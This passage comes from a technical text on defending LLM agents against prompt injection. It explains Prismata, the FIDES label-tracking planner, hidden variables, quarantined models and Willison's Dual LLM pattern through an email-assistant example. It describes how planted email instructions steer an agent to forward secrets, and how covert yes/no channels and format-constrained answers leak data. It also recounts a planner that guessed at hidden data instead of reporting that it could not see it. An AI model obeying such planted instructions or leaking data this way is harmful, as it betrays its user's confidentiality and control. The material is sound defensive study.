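An attacker can mislead both checks only if their text is in the chain and no cue comes before it. Villa and colleagues searched 5,664 saved pages for such places. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1,086 (1.2%) had something below them that an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those (0.1% of the total) had no earlier cue. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site, and 15 were other kinds of element.

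These numbers are encouraging, but language models identified the untrusted content and the cues, so the count includes any mistakes they made. An attacker can also choose where to write, and one exposed button on a popular site might be enough. Webmail would be a hard case because each row of an inbox is usually clickable and includes a subject line that the sender wrote. Prismata would depend on the site having named the message list clearly.

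Villa and colleagues then tested an agent running GPT-5.4-mini on simulated websites, using three kinds of malicious pop-up. Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without attacks, the agent's task completion rate fell from 29.9% to 26.6% with Prismata. The main test covered only pop-ups. The researchers also tried a few WASP attacks, but these provide little evidence of Prismata's effect because only one succeeded without it.

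They also compared the models' labels with an expert's on 20 ordinary pages. The most cautious model, GPT-5.4-nano, withheld about 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed. Of the elements it let through, the expert would also have allowed 98.7%. The remaining 1.3% could matter a great deal if it included the wrong button. Labelling raised the model costs for a set of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even with saved labels reused on similar pages.

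Prismata's labels cover origin and permitted actions, but not who may read the data. If Alex's assistant answered his mail through a web page, the reply box would be part of the task, so Prismata would let the assistant type Priya's figures into a message to Marco.

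## Carrying labels through the model

Once the emails have labels, the software also needs a label for whatever the model writes after reading them. Costa and colleagues use a cautious rule, in which the model's response takes the join of the labels of everything in its prompt. If *h* is the list of messages so far and *T* is the list of tool descriptions, then

label(response) = label(*h*) ⊔ label(*T*).

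Suppose Alex's assistant reads emails from Priya and Marco, then drafts a reply to Priya that quotes her message word for word. The quotation gets the reader list {Alex}, so the assistant is not allowed to send it to Priya, even though she wrote it.

### Why every input counts

In ordinary code, a tracker can follow individual values. If a program multiplies a price by a quantity, the total needs the labels of those two numbers, but not the label of a customer comment stored beside them. An LLM, however, computes each new token from all the tokens before it, and nobody can yet inspect that computation and prove that a particular email had no effect on a particular reply. Costa and colleagues therefore treat the model as a function of the messages and the tool descriptions, and assume nothing about its internals. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis* (2024), Siddiqui and colleagues instead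 estimate each input's influence, which is more permissive.

Tool descriptions appear in the formula because a planner could choose which tools to offer the model based on data it has read. The simplest planner always offers the same tools, so their descriptions have the lowest label, ⊥, meaning trusted and readable by everyone.

The formula has no term for the model, because Costa and colleagues assume the model is trusted and public. If Alex's company had fine-tuned the model on its internal mail, the model could repeat some of that mail in a reply that the software labels as public. The developer would then have to give the conversation a stricter label from the start.

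### The loop and the basic planner

Costa and colleagues divide the work between a loop, which contacts the model, the tools and the user, and the planner's code, which determines the loop's next step. That step is to query the model, call a tool, or finish with an answer.

Their basic planner (Algorithm 5 in the paper) stores the list of messages and the context label, which is the join of the labels of all those messages. When a message with label ℓ arrives, the planner adds it to the list and updates the context label *c*:

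*c*_new = *c* ⊔ ℓ.

If the message came from the user or a tool, the planner has the loop query the model with the whole list, labelled *c*_new. If the message is the model's request for a tool, the planner has the loop call the tool, and labels the choice of tool and each argument with ℓ. If the message is the model's final answer, the planner has the loop return it with the label ℓ.

The model wrote its request after reading the whole list, so ℓ already equals the context label. The recipient, subject and body of an outgoing email therefore all have the same label, so the basic planner cannot distinguish a recipient Alex named from one that appeared in an email.

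The loop (Algorithm 4) checks the policy before every tool call. If the call passes, the loop runs the tool and labels the result as follows:

label(result) = ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ τ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ τ(xₖ).

Here ℓ_call is the label on the choice of tool, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the arguments, and τ(x₁) to τ(xₖ) are the labels of the stored items the tool may read. The loop also gives this label to every stored item the tool may change. For example, if the assistant saves a draft after reading the outsider's email, the file with the draft becomes untrusted too.

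A developer has to list what each tool may read and change, and some cases are easy to get wrong. For example, a tool that adds a line to a file should count as reading that file, even if it never returns the contents. Otherwise the file's new label might be less restrictive than its old one, even though the file still contains the old data.

Algorithm 4 ends the run if a call fails the policy check. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead returned the refusal to the planner as a tool message, so the agent could continue with the rest of the task.

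### Tracing the inbox

Suppose the assistant fetches the three emails one at a time, starting with Priya's, and replies only after reading them all. The mail tool labels each email separately, and the policy allows all three reads because reading mail is not a consequential action.

| Message added | Its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's instruction | T, everyone | T, everyone |
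| Request for Priya's email | T, everyone | T, everyone |
| Priya's email | T, {Alex, Priya} | T, {Alex, Priya} |
| Request for Marco's email | T, {Alex, Priya} | T, {Alex, Priya} |
| Marco's email | T, {Alex} | T, {Alex} |
| Request for the outsider's email | T, {Alex} | T, {Alex} |
| The outsider's email | U, {Alex} | U, {Alex} |
| Request to send a message | U, {Alex} | U, {Alex} |

Marco's email is labeled with the readers {Alex, Marco} in the mailbox, but with only {Alex} when it reaches the planner. The assistant requested it after reading Priya's email, which could have influenced the choice of what to fetch, so the loop joins the call's label with the email's label.

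The loop then checks the request to send a message. The integrity rule requires the join of ℓ_call and all the argument labels to be trusted, but all of these labels are untrusted. The readers rule requires every recipient to be on the message's reader list, which now contains only Alex. Both rules therefore block the request to forward Priya's email, which came from the planted instruction. They would also block an honest reply to Priya or Marco, because neither rule depends on the message's text.

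The assistant can still give Alex an answer, labeled (U, {Alex}). Costa and colleagues suggest that the application could use this label to warn him that the answer draws on untrusted material, or withhold the answer. A developer can also move the policy check earlier, so that it covers final answers and model queries. That would matter if, for example, an outside company ran the model and Alex's employer did not allow that company to see the sales figures.

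Alex's own instruction also needs a label. Costa and colleagues normally label the opening messages as trusted and public, though they allow other labels. If Alex mentions a confidential figure in an instruction labelled public, the readers rule won't stop the assistant from repeating the figure to anyone until another message narrows the reader list. Labelling the instruction {Alex} instead would stop the basic planner from sending mail to anyone else, because every message it writes draws on that instruction.

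### Label creep

In the trace, the context label becomes more restrictive three times. The basic planner can never lower it, since *c* ⊑ *c* ⊔ ℓ for any labels *c* and ℓ. This causes label creep, where every later tool call inherits the outsider's untrusted label, even if his email had nothing to do with the call.

Software in use today works the same way. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant for the command line, has an experimental mode that keeps one context label. According to Microsoft, the mode updates this label whenever it receives a tool result and attaches the label to each call. Microsoft warns in its Agent Framework documentation that after an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report.

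Under the join rule, everything the model wrote after reading the report has the same label, so the developer would have to drop those messages along with the report. A summary of the conversation would have that label too, because the model writes it from the tainted messages. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to individual messages and labels that decay when the software compacts a long history. Letting a label decay would require a reason to believe that the untrusted text no longer had an influence.

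Some of the resulting restrictions are unnecessary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read the top three emails and send them to a named person on Slack. The user's request determines both tool calls and the recipient, and only the message text comes from the emails. But the basic planner requests the second call after reading the emails, so the call is labeled untrusted. Storing the emails in a hidden variable avoids this, because the planner can pass them on without reading them.

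An agent can also taint its context needlessly. In one of the Slack tasks that Costa and colleagues tested, the agent fetched the list of channels even though the task already named the right one. The channel names counted as untrusted, so fetching them lowered the agent's integrity. Many of their banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy then blocked the payment. That restriction was justified, because an attacker who could edit the file could otherwise have decided whom to pay.

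How much label creep matters depends on the tools' policies. Many of the travel tasks needed only tools that the policy allowed in an untrusted context, as long as no confidential data leaked, so the basic planner had little trouble with them. In the other three environments, the policy checks prevented it from completing a large share of the tasks it could otherwise have done.

### The order of reading

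Now suppose the assistant answers each email before fetching the next. After it reads Priya's email, the context label is (T, {Alex, Priya}), so the assistant may reply to her. It then reads Marco's email, the reader list shrinks to {Alex}, and the readers rule blocks the reply to Marco. If it starts with Marco's email, it can reply to him but not to Priya. The reply to Marco can't reveal the sales figures, because the model hasn't read them yet. If the outsider's email comes first, the integrity rule blocks both replies.

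All six possible orders end with the same context label, (U, {Alex}), because joins give the same result in any order. The number of replies differs because the loop checks each reply against the context label at that moment. One colleague gets a reply in four of the orders, and neither does in the two that begin with the outsider's email. If the assistant reads everything before replying, as in the trace, nobody gets a reply in any order.

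An outsider can exploit this without planting instructions. Many mail programs list the newest messages first, so an ordinary email that arrives just before the assistant starts work may be the first one it reads. The assistant then needs approval to send anything for the rest of the run. Nothing leaks, but Alex loses the benefit of having an assistant.

GitHub's agentic workflows avoid this problem by fixing the agent's label before it starts. GitHub Next describes labels with one set of tags for secrecy and another for integrity. The agent may read a resource only if the agent has all the resource's secrecy tags and the resource has all the integrity tags that the agent requires. It may write to a resource only if the resource has all the agent's secrecy tags and no integrity tags that the agent lacks.

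If Alex's assistant worked this way and required trusted data, it could never read the outsider's email, so that email couldn't stop it from replying to colleagues. The order in which it read messages wouldn't matter. But the assistant also couldn't summarise the outsider's email for Alex, and someone would have to choose the assistant's label before knowing what the task required. An assistant cleared to read Priya's mail would be bound by her restrictions throughout the run, even if it never opened one of her messages. A context label that rises as the agent reads is more flexible, but its effects are harder to predict.

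### When a tool declares its own label

Microsoft's release announcement describes a rule for the Agent Framework that is similar to the paper's, in which a tool result inherits the most restrictive combination of its inputs' labels. But the framework departs from the paper's rule when a developer has declared an integrity label for a tool, because that label overrides the inputs' combined label.

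If the declared label is "untrusted", both rules make the result untrusted. They differ when a tool declared trusted receives an untrusted argument. Suppose the outsider's email asks Alex's company to pay a supplier. The assistant keeps the email in a hidden variable, so the context stays trusted. It extracts the supplier's name into another hidden variable and passes it to the company's accounts database, which the developer has declared trusted. The database returns a bank account number.

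Algorithm 4 labels the account number untrusted because the outsider chose the name that the assistant looked up. The framework's rule labels it trusted because it comes from the database. If the payment policy requires a trusted account number, it blocks the payment under Algorithm 4 and allows it under the framework's rule. The account does belong to a supplier, but the outsider chose which supplier gets the money.

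The override is reasonable when any record the tool could return would be safe to use. If an outsider's email causes the assistant to look up an office's opening hours, the worst result is the correct hours for the wrong office. Inheriting the argument's label is safer for payments, where the wrong record can cause as much harm as a false one.

The difference matters less when the planner reads the untrusted email directly, because the context is then already untrusted and adding a trusted result doesn't change that. The override mainly affects agents that use hidden variables, or that store a result with its own label and use it later.

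### What explicit secrecy guarantees

Costa and colleagues argue that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that Schoepe and colleagues defined in 2016. The definition uses the two-level lattice of public (L) and secret (H) data. A datastore *d* contains the value of every item that the tools can read or change. Two datastores are low-equivalent, written *d₁* =_L *d₂*, if every public item has the same value in both. The attacker can see every change to a public item.

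During a run, the agent makes some sequence of tool calls. Let *g* be the function that applies this exact sequence to a datastore. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every datastore *d₁* and every *g* that results from a complete or partial run on *d₁*,

for all *d₂*: *d₁* =_L *d₂* ⇒ *g*(*d₁*) =_L *g*(*d₂*).

Under this definition, replaying the calls that the agent actually made on a datastore that differs only in its secrets must leave the public items with the same values. An attacker who sees the public effects of those calls therefore can't rule out any set of secrets that was possible before. The definition assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same prompt.

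Taken literally, the definition can miss leaks that pass through the model, because the function *g* includes the arguments of each call as fixed text. Suppose the model reads Priya's figures and types them into a public post. Replaying the call on a datastore with different figures publishes the same text, so the public items match and the definition counts no leak. It does catch a leak inside a single tool, such as a function that reads a secret file and publishes its contents. The loop's readers rule is stricter than the definition and blocks the post, because the typed figures have the context's label.

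### Leaks through the choice of action

A stronger property, non-interference, also covers the agent's decisions. Let *A*(*d*) be the datastore after the agent has run on *d* from the start and chosen its own calls. Non-interference requires that

for all *d₁*, *d₂*: *d₁* =_L *d₂* ⇒ *A*(*d₁*) =_L *A*(*d₂*).

Explicit secrecy replays one fixed sequence of calls on both datastores, whereas non-interference lets the agent choose its calls again on the second one. The agent violates non-interference if different secrets lead it to make different calls and the attacker can see the difference. This kind of leak is an implicit flow. An explicit flow carries the data itself into the result.

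Suppose Alex tells the assistant to set his chat status to "busy" if the quarterly sales missed their target, so that he can prepare for a difficult meeting. The tool that sets the status takes no arguments, and all his colleagues can see his status. The assistant reads Priya's figures and calls the tool. If Marco knows about the instruction, he can now tell from the status that sales missed the target.

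This leak satisfies explicit secrecy, because replaying the call sets the status to "busy" whatever the figures are. It violates non-interference, because with better figures the assistant wouldn't have called the tool. The readers rule doesn't stop the call, because it checks the labels of arguments and this call has none.

The developer could close the gap by applying the readers rule to ℓ_call, the label on the choice of tool. But after reading Priya's email, the assistant could not take any action that Marco could see, even changing Alex's status to "at lunch". Costa and colleagues reject non-interference for this reason. They say enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding any call that may change public data after any call that may have read secret data. They accept that an attacker who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn a limited amount from it.

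With the basic planner, accepting these leaks gains little, because every argument already has the context's label. Once the context is secret, the readers rule blocks every public call except those without arguments. The weaker property is more useful for planners with hidden variables, which can pass a public document to a public tool even when the context is secret. The document contains no secrets, although the decision to send it might reveal one.

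A series of such choices can reveal a lot, even though each one reveals very little. Any seven-digit sales figure fits into 24 yes-or-no signals, since 2²⁴ is more than ten million. An agent that set Alex's status to "busy" or "available" at each of 24 agreed times could transmit the whole number without putting it in an argument. An honest agent has no reason to do this, but an attacker could plant an instruction telling it to.

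### The integrity check covers decisions

Explicit secrecy concerns confidentiality and doesn't limit who may steer the agent. An instruction planted in the outsider's email can steer the assistant into sending the forwarded message, even if that message contains none of the email's text. An integrity check that tracked only explicit flows would miss this attack.

The integrity rule catches it because the rule includes ℓ_call. Once the assistant has read the outsider's email, its choice of tool is untrusted, whatever the arguments are. When Costa and colleagues applied this rule in their AgentDojo experiments, they checked only the label on the choice and ignored the arguments. The rule also stops the 24 status changes if the developer has marked the status tool as consequential. If the developer considered the tool harmless and exempted it, an outsider could use it to extract Priya's figures.

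Checking decisions is more practical for integrity than for secrecy because the integrity rule restricts only consequential actions. An assistant with an untrusted context can still read more mail, search files and answer Alex. A similar secrecy rule would have to restrict every action that someone without access to the secret could observe, including many that are otherwise harmless.

The integrity rule still can't prevent every kind of outside influence, because the loop checks only the calls that the agent tries to make. The outsider's email could persuade the assistant that Priya's message needs no reply. The assistant would then make no call for the policy to check, and Alex might not notice the missing reply. The email could also make the assistant perform hundreds of needless reads and model queries. Costa and colleagues list running up an agent's costs as a possible aim of an attacker,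 and limits on spending or steps would handle that better than labels.

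## Keeping untrusted data out of the planner's context

An agent can avoid much of this label creep by not reading restricted data. To forward an email, the planner needs to identify the email and the recipient, but it doesn't need the text. The software can store the text outside the context and give the planner a name for it.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model has tools and reads only trusted input, mainly the user's requests. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes an attacker could take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores their results and passes text to the models.

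In Willison's example, a user requests a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email and assigns it to $VAR1, where the controller stores the text. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model's answer contains the name $VAR2, which the controller replaces with the summary when it displays the answer to the user. Only the quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the email's text, including any planted instruction.

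Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

Willison's pattern also has no labels. If Alex asks for a document to be sent to the address in the latest email, the privileged model can pass a variable containing an outsider's address as the recipient, and the controller has no rule for refusing. In 2025, Willison wrote that CaMeL, which checks where the data in each step may go, addresses a flaw in his pattern. CaMeL writes its plan as code before reading the data, while FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop and labels the variables.

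### Passing data by name

Costa and colleagues first describe a simpler variable-passing planner (Algorithm 3 in the paper), which hides every tool result. Alongside the list of messages, it keeps a memory that maps names to stored values. A result passes through it as follows:

1. The tool returns a value, such as three emails.
2. The planner creates a new name, such as #read_emails_0, and stores the value under it.
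3. The planner adds a tool message that contains only the name.
4. The model reads the name and requests another tool, with #read_emails_0 as an argument.
5. A function called EXPAND replaces the name with the stored value, and the loop runs the tool.

The model has to copy these names exactly. Costa and colleagues built each name from the tool, the item's position and the field, so that the model could tell what kind of data each one stood for. Constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a model can produce so that its output fits a required format, can guarantee that the model writes only names that exist, but the model can still pick the wrong one. In the experiments, GPT-4o sometimes confused two names and took the wrong action.

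### Hiding only what would raise the context label

A planner that sees nothing but names can't even tell who wrote to Alex. FIDES therefore hides a piece of data only if showing it would make the context label more restrictive. Its HIDE function (part of Algorithm 6) starts with the whole result and compares the result's label ℓ with the context label *c*:

- If ℓ ⋢ *c*, meaning that ℓ is not at or below *c*, HIDE stores the whole value and its label under a new name.
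- If ℓ ⊑ *c* and the value is a list or record, HIDE checks each part in the same way.
- If ℓ ⊑ *c* and the value is a single item, such as a number or a piece of text, HIDE leaves it visible.

Anything visible has a label at or below *c*, so *c* ⊔ ℓ = *c* and the context label doesn't change.

Suppose Alex's assistant fetches all three emails while its context is still trusted and readable by everyone. The developer has labelled the list itself and the senders' addresses as trusted and public, so HIDE leaves those visible and replaces the three bodies with names. It hides the outsider's text because that text is untrusted, and Priya's and Marco's because their reader lists are narrower than "everyone". The context label therefore stays (T, everyone).

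The assistant can now send Priya a reply that quotes her message. Under the basic planner, the quotation had the reader list {Alex}. Now EXPAND retrieves it with its original label, (T, {Alex, Priya}), so the readers rule allows the reply but still blocks sending that text to Marco. The order in which the assistant fetches the emails no longer matters, because their labels never accumulate in the context.

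If the list took its label from its contents, as unlabelled lists do under Microsoft's MCP convention, that label would be too restrictive to pass HIDE's first comparison, and HIDE would replace the entire inbox with a single variable name.

Hiding confidential text also has a drawback, because the planner can't write a thoughtful answer to an email it hasn't read. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues hid data only if its integrity label marked it as untrusted, and they relied on policies to prevent leaks. Microsoft's Agent Framework does the same by default, replacing untrusted results with references but letting private, trusted results into the context. In Alex's case, the planner would read Priya's and Marco's emails, so its context would again become readable only by Alex.

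Even when the software hides untrusted text, the planner can use the structure of the data. In one Slack task, the user asked the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The channel names were untrusted, so the planner received only variables, and it passed each one to the tool that reads messages. The tool's results hid the contents of the messages but let the planner count them. One channel had none, so the planner added Alice to it. It solved the task without reading any untrusted text, but anyone able to create an empty channel could have determined which channel Alice was added to.

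### A trusted call with an untrusted argument

Hidden variables also let the parts of one tool call have different labels, which the basic planner can't do. In Alex's inbox, the assistant can choose to forward the outsider's email while its own context is trusted. The choice of tool and the recipient Alex named are labeled T, and the message body is labeled U.

For a tool such as send_message(recipient, message), Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted choice and a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted body. Combined with the readers rule, the policy is

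integrity(ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ_recipient) = T, and every recipient ∈ readers(ℓ_message).

The recipient and the body get different treatment because whoever controls the recipient decides who gets the data. Controlling the body only changes what the recipient reads, and people forward strangers' emails every day. A payment tool could similarly require a trusted account number and amount but accept any text in the reference line. Which arguments need trusted values depends on the tool. If a file-writing tool saves a script that another program will run, the contents matter as much as the file name.

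A policy that checks only the choice of tool loses this protection. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to send the sales figures to "the address in the latest email", which came from the outsider. The planner chooses the tool on Alex's instruction, so that choice is trusted, but the address isn't. The policy above blocks the call. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for sending email. It allowed calls that failed the readers check as long as the choice of tool was trusted, whatever the labels on the arguments, so it would have let the assistant send the figures to the outsider.

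### Asking a quarantined model

A model has to read the emails to summarize them. FIDES provides a tool called query_llm that sends a question and the contents of chosen variables to a quarantined model. The answer is stored in a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables in the query. The planner can then pass the summary on by the variable's name.

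The design doesn't depend on the quarantined model resisting an attack. In Microsoft's example, the model may follow a planted instruction and write a request to read a file of passwords. The model has no tools, so the request is just text in an untrusted variable. The planner can still be at risk if it reads the quarantined model's summary, because an injection can make that model copy the attacker's instructions into it. Willison therefore forbids showing such text to the planner, even after it has passed through several models.

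SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, gives its quarantined model only one objective and the relevant inputs, with no tools and no record of the plan. Fixed instructions tell the model to use only those inputs and to return a single object in the format the planner specified. If it can't meet the objective, it should return a failure value where the format provides one. Such a value is useful when a developer asks whether an email contains a meeting request, because a model limited to "true" and "false" has to guess when the email is unclear.

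How the planner divides its questions also matters. If it asks for one summary of all three emails, the result has the label (U, {Alex}), and the outsider's text can distort the account of Priya's figures. If it queries each email separately, the outsider can corrupt only the summary of his own message, and the summary of Priya's keeps the label (T, {Alex, Priya}). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds this kind of separation into a programming language for agents. One example extracts postcodes from three addresses, using a temporary copy of the conversation for each, so that no address can affect how the model handles the others. Separate queries require more model calls. Microsoft suggests using a cheaper model for quarantined queries and notes that hiding long texts also saves tokens in the main model's context.

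### Revealing a small answer

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the hidden data. For these cases, FIDES provides an inspect tool, which puts a variable's contents into the context and joins the variable's label with the context label. If the planner inspects the outsider's whole email, its context becomes untrusted, just as the basic planner's would.

FIDES can reduce what the planner has to read. The planner gives query_llm an output format, such as a Boolean (true or false) or an enumeration (one choice from a fixed list), and constrained decoding restricts the quarantined model's answer to that format. Willison had already allowed this exception in 2023, writing that if the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

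Costa and colleagues add the format to the label. They arrange types in a lattice according to how much information a value can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A value with *k* possible settings carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a Boolean carries at most one bit and a choice from three options at most about 1.58. A string has no fixed limit. The full label is a pair (ℓ, μ) of a security label ℓ and a type μ, and the software joins it like any other pair of labels.

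A policy can now refuse a payment in a context labelled (U, string) but allow a calendar entry in one labelled (U, bool) (reader lists are omitted here). This is because an attacker who controls a string can introduce an instruction the planner would never have generated on its own, while one who controls a Boolean can only choose between two continuations that the planner derives from trusted input.

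The trusted opening messages in the context must have the bottom type in the type order, however long they are. If Alex's instruction had the type string, joining its label with that of an untrusted Boolean would give (U, string), the same label as an untrusted email, so HIDE would no longer hide such emails. With the bottom type, the context label after the planner inspects the Boolean is (U, bool). HIDE still hides the emails because string ⋢ bool, even though they are no less trusted than the Boolean.

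Treating a small untrusted value as trusted is a form of endorsement, and allowing a small secret value in a message to someone outside its reader list is declassification. Both are exceptions the developer makes to the ordinary rule. The value's type measures how large the exception is, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Three tasks under different planners

Costa and colleagues use three tasks to compare the planners:

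1. Read the top three emails and send them to a named person on Slack.
2. Summarise the top three emails and send the summary to that person.
3. Check the top three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event.

Each plan is judged by a simple policy, P\*, under which a tool call counts as safe if the model generated it from trusted input. P\* covers the model's decision to make the call but not the contents of any variables the call includes.

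The first two tasks are data-independent, meaning that one fixed sequence of tool calls solves them whatever the emails contain. If *D* is the set of possible starting states, and ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) is the set of action sequences that solve task *t* from state *d*, then *t* is data-independent when

⋂_{*d* ∈ *D*} ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅.

In words, there is at least one sequence that works for every state. The definition ignores model queries, and the sequence can refer to data by name, so sending #read_emails_0 is the same step whatever the inbox contains. The third task is data-dependent. It calls for a calendar entry only when the inbox contains a meeting request, so no single sequence works for every inbox.

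| Planner | Forward emails | Summarise and send | Create a meeting if requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Completes it, but breaks P\* | Completes it, but breaks P\* | Completes it, but breaks P\* if there is a request |
| Variable-passing, with inspect | Completes it within P\* | Has to inspect the emails, which breaks P\* | Has to inspect the emails, which breaks P\* |
| Variable-passing, with quarantined model but no inspect | Completes it within P\* | Completes it within P\* | Can't find out whether to create the event |
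| FIDES | Completes it within P\* | Completes it within P\* | Inspects one Boolean, which needs a looser policy than P\* |

For the first task, the variable-passing planner makes the same two calls as the basic planner, but it puts the variable #read_emails_0 in the second call instead of reading the emails. For the second task, it adds an LLM query between the two calls and sends the variable #query_llm_0.

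FIDES needs five calls for the third task. It reads the emails, asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and inspects the Boolean answer. If the answer is true, it queries the model again to extract the event's details into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting the Boolean technically breaks P\*, and they propose a policy that lets FIDES call the calendar tool after inspecting a Boolean.

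That last call needs more caution than the single bit would warrant, because the event details include a list of participants that the quarantined model took from untrusted emails. If the calendar sends invitations automatically, the participants are recipients, and the policy for send_message would require a trusted list. Without that requirement, an outsider could use a meeting request to make Alex's assistant invite strangers. A safer version would put the event only on Alex's calendar and ask him before inviting anyone.

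*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) takes a different approach to scheduling. A quarantined model reads an email thread and returns a list of proposed times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. The privileged model compares these with the user's calendar, then either proposes other times or books the meeting. The meeting's description stays in a hidden variable. The other person's text therefore never reaches the model that can see the user's private appointments.

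By Costa and colleagues' count, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. A planner that can't see the data it needs should stop and report the problem, but it may guess instead. In one banking task, the agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift, but the software had hidden the payment descriptions from the planner. The planner guessed that the payment dated 1 January was the gift and reported its amount. The answer was correct, but only because there was no other payment that day.

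### When the bit is wrong

Restricting an answer's format limits what it can express but does not ensure that it is true. In a travel example from Costa and colleagues, the user wants a room at a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The planner never reads the reviews. It queries the quarantined model, inspects a single answer, "true", and reserves the room. An instruction planted in a review could change that one-bit answer from "false" to "true", and the planner would book a bad hotel.

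Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the agent with false information from their threat model, because these attacks leave the agent's task unchanged. That is a reasonable boundary for a defence against injected commands, but a user whose agent books a hotel based on false information still has to pay for it. Kravchenko and colleagues are more explicit about this problem in APPA, where a separate branch of the agent reads the untrusted data and returns an answer in a fixed format. A hijacked branch can still return a false value that fits the format, so the answer remains untrusted unless whoever deploys the system has decided to accept it.

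A developer can make that decision by assuming the attacker chooses the answer. The exception is probably worth having if the worst result is an unwanted entry on Alex's calendar, which he can delete, but it isn't worth having if the answer releases a payment. The same test applies to enumerations. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. An attacker who controls that choice can pick forwarding, so the rules on recipients and readers have to be safe for that option too.

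Combining many answers can reduce the influence of one dishonest source. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on its relevance. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. One planted review usually can't move a median far, however extreme its score, but an attacker who can post dozens of reviews can still move it.

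Garby and colleagues object that exceptions based on small types are hard to audit, because someone reviewing a run can't tell an intended exception from a leak. Their language has an explicit "endorse" operation, so each exception appears in the program's code. There is also little direct evidence on how well FIDES's version works. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so their results don't measure how often a false Boolean would cause harm.

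### How small answers add up

The type in the context label doesn't record how many answers the planner has seen. Joining a label with itself changes nothing, so bool ⊔ bool = bool, and the label is the same after one Boolean as after a hundred. A policy that accepts one Boolean will accept any number of them unless the software keeps a separate count.

An attacker who controls *n* answers with *k* options each can produce *k*ⁿ combinations. Ten Booleans give 1,024 possible contexts, and the planner could act differently in each. Ordinary tasks can easily involve more answers than that. If the assistant asks whether each of 200 emails is urgent, and an outsider sent half of them, the outsider controls 100 bits. That is enough to encode 20 letters, though nothing prompts the planner to read yes-or-no answers as a message.

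The risk is greater when the agent assembles small answers into text. A planner that extracted a file name one letter at a time would comply with a rule against free text but still rebuild the attacker's string. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this kind of reconstruction. Even a format that looks short can carry a lot of information. The calendars in their tests have nine one-hour slots a day for seven days. If the quarantined model can include or omit each of those 63 slots, its answer carries up to 63 bits.

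For secrets, the total amount of information the planner receives matters even if nobody is trying to inject an instruction. A planner could learn Priya's exact sales figure by asking 24 Boolean questions that each halve the remaining range, and its context would still have the type bool. If the readers rule made an exception for Booleans, the assistant could then write the exact figure in a message to Marco. A single bit may also be the whole secret, as with Alex's chat status.

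CaMeL has a leak that grows in a similar way, according to Garby and colleagues. When its policy check stops a program, CaMeL retries in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover. Whether the check stops an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. An attacker who can make the loop repeat with a different question each time can extract the entire secret.

Numbers also need limits. Jacob and colleagues allow any integer or decimal, reasoning that a number can't contain a command. That may be enough to prevent injection, but a sufficiently long integer can encode a complete email, so allowing any number doesn't protect secrets. Kravchenko and colleagues accept only integers within a fixed range, decimals of fixed precision, and lists of limited size. They point out that even these can leak a little, so a format check alone is never enough to relabel a secret value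 as public.

### A manipulated summary stays manipulated

Hidden variables keep untrusted data from influencing the planner's choices, but the data itself can still be corrupted. In the second task, one of the three emails could contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. The planner would send it without seeing its contents, and the plan would still satisfy P\*. An outsider could also insert a false claim that sales had collapsed, and Alex's manager would receive it from Alex's account.

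Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could prevent this by requiring trusted arguments as well as a trusted choice of tool. That policy would rule out the second task, and even the first, for mail from outsiders. They didn't count such cases as successful injections in their experiments. One AgentDojo attack only tries to make the agent tell the user that a particular place is gorgeous and worth a visit. It changes no tool calls and leaks no data, so none of their policies forbids it.

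FIDES can also leave a variable's name in its final answer to the user, and the application can then replace the name with the variable's text without querying the model again. The inserted text keeps its own label, so a warning can cover that passage instead of the whole answer, though it helps only if Alex pays attention to it.

Text shown to the user can also trick them into leaking data themselves. Willison describes a planted instruction that makes the quarantined model encode everything in its prompt as a string of seemingly meaningless characters. The summary then invites the user to paste the string into a website in return for a funny picture. The assistant makes no tool call, so a check on tool calls wouldn't stop the attack. Willison is generally sceptical of using models to detect injections, but he thinks one that warned users about requests like this might be worthwhile, because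 a false alarm would do little harm.

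## Tracking labels in a plan written before the data are read

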